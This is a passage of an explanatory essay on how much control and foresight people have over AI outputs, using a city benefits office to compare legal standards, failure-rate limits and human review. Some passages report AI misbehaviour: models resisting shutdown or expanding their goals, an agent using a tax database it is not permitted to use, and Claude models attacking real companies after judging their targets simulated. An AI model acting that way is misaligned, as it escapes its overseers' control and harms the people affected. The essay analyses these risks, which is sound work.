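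In another experiment, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues found that people had more control over an image model when they chose among pictures they could see than when they rewrote prompts whose results they couldn't predict. In each round, people could keep their current picture or take one of two suggestions. That choice conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, much less than a new prompt can. When the researchers had trained the system to make useful suggestions, the average improvement was more than twice as large as with prompts. The final picture was closer to the target than the first in 74 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for prompts.

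Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a measure that does take account of prompts, though only for text. They compare the probability that a model would produce text y with the prompt x and without it:

contribution = [log p(y|x) − log p(y)] / [−log p(y)]

One measure of human input is the share of a text's information that the prompt supplies. If a text has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ without the prompt and 1 in 2³⁰⁰ with it, the prompt supplies 700 of its 1,000 bits, or 70 percent. In two examples from real conversations with ChatGPT, a request to edit a text scored 92.86 percent and a creative-writing request scored 16.14 percent. When human judges compared 1,500 pairs of texts, they chose the higher-scoring text as the one with more human input in 95.93 percent of pairs. The researchers had left out pairs with similar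 scores, which would have been harder to judge.

Xie and colleagues warn against equating this share of information with creativity or originality, and say that selecting and editing outputs may matter separately for copyright. The measure also doesn't distinguish the user's own work from someone else's in the prompt. Someone who pastes in a stranger's poem and asks for light editing would score as highly as the poet submitting the same prompt.

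### Stakes and the choice of requests

The number of bits a decision conveys doesn't measure its importance. A decision to cancel a missile strike or let it proceed conveys at most 1 bit, while choosing one of sixteen fonts for the report about it can convey 4. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot that can either give a person control of seven switches, which are irrelevant to all four of the person's possible goals, or let the person reach whichever goal they choose. Over three steps, the switches give the person 9 bits of empowerment and the useful help gives 3.7, so a robot designed to maximise human empowerment would choose the switches.

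An examiner can avoid some of this by measuring influence separately for each feature that matters. A manager's instructions might have 3 bits of influence over the tone of refund letters and none over who gets a refund. Adding these together would hide the manager's lack of influence over who gets a refund. But somebody has to decide first which features matter, because information theory can't determine that.

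The result also depends on which requests the examiner tries. Influence can't exceed the uncertainty about the request, so a test with two equally likely requests can't measure more than 1 bit of influence, even in a system that could respond correctly to thousands. How much the requests differ matters too. An image generator might respond perfectly to requests for a cat, a car, a castle and a cloud, but produce almost the same picture for four requests for a cat, each with a slightly different expression.

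Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, found that this dependence is large in practice. They used control theory to estimate which results people can get from a model and whether they can get them regardless of the starting prompt. Controllability varied considerably between models and tasks, and the models were seldom fully controllable even on simple tasks.

Empowerment does not depend on how often people make each request, but it still depends on which requests the examiner includes. Two figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same list of requests and the same level of description. A sample of real users' requests is a good start, but it may mostly ask for things the model would have done anyway. The test also needs requests that go against the model's defaults, such as a metaphor about time without a river or a picture of a party without a cake.

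## How much predictability is enough

Measurements of output spread, influence and forecasting show how much control and foresight people have, but not how much they need. Three areas of law set standards for this, each for its own purposes, and the standards have little in common. The weapons column below follows the ICRC's reading of the law, which not every government shares.

| | US copyright | Autonomous weapons | EU data protection |
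|---|---|---|---|
| What a person must do | Determine the expression, without necessarily foreseeing it | Foresee the effects well enough to keep them lawful | Decide the case, without necessarily foreseeing the system's output |
| Who | Whoever claims to be the author | The commander who activates the weapon | A reviewer with the authority to change the outcome |
| When | While the work takes shape | Before activation, and during the attack if anyone can intervene | After the system's output, before the decision takes effect |
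| What can make up for missing foresight | Human work that survives in the output, or creative edits to it | Limits on targets, area, time and number of strikes | Reading the file and overruling the system |
| What the test protects | Human creativity | Civilians and others whom the law shields from attack | The person whom the decision affects |

### One benefits office under three tests

Suppose a city receives 10,000 claims for housing benefit a month and has an AI agent decide them. The head of the office writes the agent's instructions and two standard paragraphs for the letters. The agent reads each claim, approves or refuses it, adds an explanation to the letter and sends it. In tests on old claims, 2 percent of the agent's decisions were wrong. The head of the office can't predict which of next month's decisions will be wrong or how the explanations will be worded.

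Whatever the error rate, under the US Copyright Office's test she is the author of the two standard paragraphs, because they remain in every letter, but the explanations have no human author.

The law of war doesn't apply to a benefits office, but we can borrow its test of whether she can foresee and limit the effects. She knows what kinds of claims come in and roughly how often the agent gets them wrong. She can also cap the sums involved and keep urgent cases, such as families facing eviction, away from the agent. She may well pass if the test requires only a reasonable degree of certainty, but she fails if it requires every possible decision to be lawful, because she expects about 200 wrong ones a month.

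Under the GDPR, the decisions are solely automated because nobody considers the individual claim. Even if the system made no errors, the city would need one of the regulation's exceptions, such as a national law that authorises these decisions and provides safeguards.

The verdicts change if the city assigns an officer to review every draft, or replaces the agent with a fixed rule that refuses everyone with savings above €10,000 and fills in a letter the head of the office wrote:

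| Arrangement | Did a person determine the expression? | Can a person foresee and limit the effects? | Did a person decide the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides and sends | Only in the standard paragraphs | Depends on how strict the test is | No |
| An officer reviews every draft | Only there and in any creative edits | More easily, if the officer catches errors | Yes, if the review is real |
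| A fixed rule fills in a letter | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The fixed rule is the most predictable of the three arrangements, but it probably fails the data protection test. The British regulator might accept it, because it treats a very simple rule as a human decision made in advance. Adding an officer makes the arrangement pass, even though it can make decisions harder to predict, since two officers may treat the same claim differently.

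The agent's predictability matters mainly to a claimant who is behind on the rent and wants the right amount of money on time. A claimant with an unusual story wants somebody to read it, and someone who wants to reprint the letters cares who wrote them.

### A fixed limit

None of the three tests sets a numerical threshold. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) finds the same gap in the EU's AI Act and in the main American and Chinese frameworks, which expect developers to keep risk acceptable without specifying an acceptable probability of failure. The paper proposes that a public authority set a maximum probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. Testers would then make small random changes to sample inputs, estimate from the model's confidence scores how often these changes cause an error, and pass or fail the system. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons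 is also a fixed limit, but not a numerical one.

Such a limit does not change when everyone's standards slip. Developers often judge a new system by how much risk it adds to what already exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 paper, warns that the total risk can then grow unnoticed because the baseline rises too. A ban also spares officials from weighing a developer's promises of future benefits each time.

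No single limit on unpredictability suits every use. A limit that applied to exact wording would ban every chatbot, while one loose enough for an image generator would be useless for weapons. Any such limit would also allow systems that do harm predictably, such as an agent that refuses every claim.

Levy and Perl avoid that last problem by limiting failures instead of surprises. Someone still has to define a failure, which is fairly easy for the automatic braking system they use as a demonstration. Their method doesn't cover deliberate attacks, and it assumes that certain confidence scores follow a bell curve. They acknowledge that this isn't always true, for example when language models face typing errors. They also cite research in which small changes of syntax made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time, so a limit that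 a model meets with one phrasing may not hold for another.

A fixed limit makes the most sense for a single kind of product that causes irreversible harm. Autonomous weapons fit that description much better than AI in general does.

### A limit that rises with the stakes

Many safety engineers would make the limit depend on how bad the failure is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a risk threshold by likelihood and severity together, and cites aviation as a precedent. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator for makers of large aircraft, sorts failures by their effects and gives each class a permitted rate:

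| Class | Typical effect on passengers | Permitted rate per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

A permitted failure rate also requires the manufacturer to forecast how often the flight controls will fail, but not on which flight. The permitted rate falls a hundredfold with each step up in severity, and failures with no effect on safety, such as a blank entertainment screen, have no limit. Engineers can therefore concentrate on the failures that endanger lives.

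Nobody could confirm the strictest limit by flying, because the rule of three would require about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers calculate the failure rate instead. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if just 1 percent of the failures hit both computers at once, perhaps because they share a faulty program, the rate rises to once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the limit.

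The FAA therefore requires makers to look for shared causes of failure and to show that no single failure leads to a catastrophe. Its numbers are guidelines, and a design that meets them still might not get approval. Makers also have to consider whether the crew would notice a fault and what they would have to do about it. Under a similar rule, a benefits office couldn't count on its reviewers without evidence of how many errors they catch.

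Much of this works because engineers can list what an aircraft's systems do and classify what happens when each one fails. Nobody can write a complete list of the errors the agent's letters might contain, which include a wrong amount, a wrong deadline, an invented law and another claimant's address. The severity of an error also depends on who reads the letter. A wrong deadline is harmless to a claimant who has already replied, but another claimant may lose her flat because of it.

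Aircraft also fly within limits set by a flight manual, whereas claimants can write anything to the agent, and a few will try to trick it. A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a second independent computer, because it will probably make many of the same mistakes. The measured failure rate may no longer hold after the provider's next update.

Aviation itself uses other methods where probabilities don't work. The FAA accepts that it may be impossible to test a complex system exhaustively, and lets makers use "development assurance", a disciplined process for writing, checking and testing requirements and designs that gets stricter as the possible harm gets worse. Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the main standard of this kind. That record excludes crashes in which software correctly carried out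 a dangerous design, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. EASA, the European regulator, is adapting the approach to machine learning under the name "learning assurance", according to its *MLEAP Final Report*.

The FAA exempts some evacuation equipment from the probability requirement because evacuations vary too much for anyone to work out the probabilities. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

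The benefits office could divide its risks in the same way. It can set numerical limits for failures it can define, such as one wrong refusal in 1,000 letters. A limit of one leaked address in 100,000 letters would be harder to confirm, because the office would need 30 months to send enough letters. The office would do better to deny the agent access to other claimants' files, so that the agent can't leak their addresses and nobody has to estimate how often it would.

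A sliding limit can also be manipulated, because whoever classifies the harm has a reason to call it minor. So far, AI developers have mostly avoided numbers. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, they usually set thresholds for what a model can do and use these as a proxy for harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0 percent on whether it stated its risk tolerance in numbers, because the framework referred only to "severe public safety risks".

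### Trading predictability for review

People can tolerate a less reliable system if they catch more of its mistakes. If N is the number of outputs, e the share that are wrong and d the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, then

errors that pass = N × e × (1 − d)

Suppose that officers at the benefits office review all 10,000 decisions a month and catch 70 percent of the errors. The city then buys a better model, and the officers, who now rarely find anything wrong, become less alert and catch only 30 percent:

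| Wrong decisions | Share caught | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| 1% | 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| 0.5% | No review | 50 | 0 | 50 |

If the new model makes a quarter as many errors, claimants are better off even though the officers are less alert. They would be slightly better off even if the city abolished review. But if the new model only halves the errors, more errors get past review than before. A buyer who looks only at the model's error rate would miss that increase.

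The officers used to find an error in about every 71 files, and with the best model they find one in 667. It's hard to stay alert when errors turn up so rarely. If a screening program could select 1,000 of the 10,000 files, and those contained half of the errors, officers who caught 70 percent of the errors in them would find 17 or 18. They now find 15 by reading all 10,000.

The formula counts all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration considers the chance of a malfunction, the chance that it harms a patient and the number of patients exposed, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Suppose each of the old model's 60 errors has a 1 percent chance of leading to an eviction. Suppose also that the chance is 10 percent for each of the better model's 35 errors, because that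 model fails mainly on complicated claims from people in serious trouble. The expected number of evictions then rises from 0.6 to 3.5 a month, even though fewer errors get through.

If the office can correct its mistakes, errors that pass review needn't be final. If all 35 are wrong refusals and 60 percent of those claimants appeal successfully, 14 mistakes remain. But a family evicted during the appeal doesn't get its flat back when it gets the money. When the harm is irreversible, only catching errors beforehand helps, and one serious error may matter more than the average number of errors.

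The average is also misleading if errors cluster. Suppose the better model makes no mistakes for 19 months, then in the twentieth, after an update, misreads one large employer's payslips and gets 1,000 claims wrong. That is still an average of 50 errors a month. If there is a 30 percent chance that the officers know the payslip format and catch every error, and a 70 percent chance that they catch none, the average number that get through is still 35 a month, but the actual total is either zero or 1,000.

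A second officer who independently caught 30 percent of the errors would reduce the 35 to about 25, but one who missed the same errors as the first would make no difference. An advantage of repeated errors is that once somebody notices the payslip problem, the office can search for the other cases and correct them, if those decisions can still be changed.

### Stopping, undoing and Microsoft's draft code

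A third position is that people don't need to foresee outputs if they can stop the system and undo what it has done. This works even for failures that nobody imagined, which a list of failures or a numerical limit can't cover.

Its weakness is that letters keep going out until someone discovers the fault. The agent sends about 333 letters a day, so if the office takes three days to discover a fault, about 1,000 letters will have gone out. If the office holds each letter for two days before sending it, about two thirds of those letters will still be in the building when the fault is discovered. But the delay helps only if someone discovers the fault, and it makes people who need the money wait longer. The office therefore has to predict how long it will take to discover faults, though it doesn't have to predict each letter.

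Stopping a system also requires that it can't or won't evade the stop button. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which the company opened for six weeks of public consultation on 14 September 2026, is meant to ensure this for Microsoft's own MAI models. They must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and they must fail at a task rather than meaningfully violate the code, as Hennis (2026) explains in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*. Autonomous work needs an agreed stopping condition, after which a model may not continue or restart without new authorisation. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, adds that models may not expand their own goals, and that any AI systems they delegate work to must respect at least the same limits.

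These rules limit what a model does without requiring anyone to predict its outputs. Suppose the head of the benefits office tells an agent to clear the backlog by Friday, and the agent can do so only by looking up incomes in a tax database it has no permission to use. Under the draft, the agent should leave the backlog uncleared. She still can't predict what Friday's letters will say, but if the model follows the code, she can rely on none of them being based on tax records.

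That "if" is also a prediction, and the bounds are only as reliable as the evidence for it. Testing whether a model follows one rule is easier than forecasting thousands of letters, but the model also has to recognise when the rule applies. The Claude models that attacked real companies had repeatedly reasoned that their targets were simulated, and a rule against attacking real systems does little to stop a model that thinks it is in an exercise.

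Microsoft doesn't yet have such evidence for this draft code. Hennis reports that the company isn't using the draft to train its models and calls it a north star rather than a guarantee of how the models perform today. Microsoft plans a revised version towards the end of the year, to guide development from 2027. The code doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts.

Even when the agent fails safely, an uncleared backlog means unpaid rent, so the office needs staff who can take over whatever the agent leaves undone.

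### When only a person will do

Some people hold that no degree of predictability is enough without human judgement. The EU's rules on automated decisions lean this way, though they allow exceptions. The ICRC's call to ban autonomous weapons that target people, however predictable the weapons are, also leans this way.

Suppose a claimant's home has burned down and her insurer has just paid her €40,000, which she will owe to a builder next week. The fixed rule disqualifies her because she has more than €10,000 in the bank, as everyone could have predicted. An officer who read her file could see that the money isn't the kind of savings the rule was meant to count. Greater predictability wouldn't help her, because nobody thought of her situation when they wrote the rule. She can also ask an officer to justify the refusal, and the officer has to answer for it.

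But an officer helps only if they read the file and notice what is unusual about it, and reviewers in experiments often missed errors. Human judgement also varies, so two families in the same position may get different decisions about the money if different officers read their files. Some decisions leave no time for human review, such as whether to fire at a missile that is seconds away.

The case for human judgement is therefore strongest where unusual circumstances are common, mistakes are harmful and there is time to read. The benefits office could let the agent approve claims in full and send every proposed refusal or reduction to an officer. If officers review 3,000 of the 10,000 claims and a careful review takes ten minutes, they would spend 500 hours a month on reviews instead of nearly 1,700. In the EU, the automatic approvals would still need a legal basis, because granting a benefit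 also has legal effects. The office would also have to give officers at least some claims without the agent's recommendation, to find out whether they reach the same decisions on their own.
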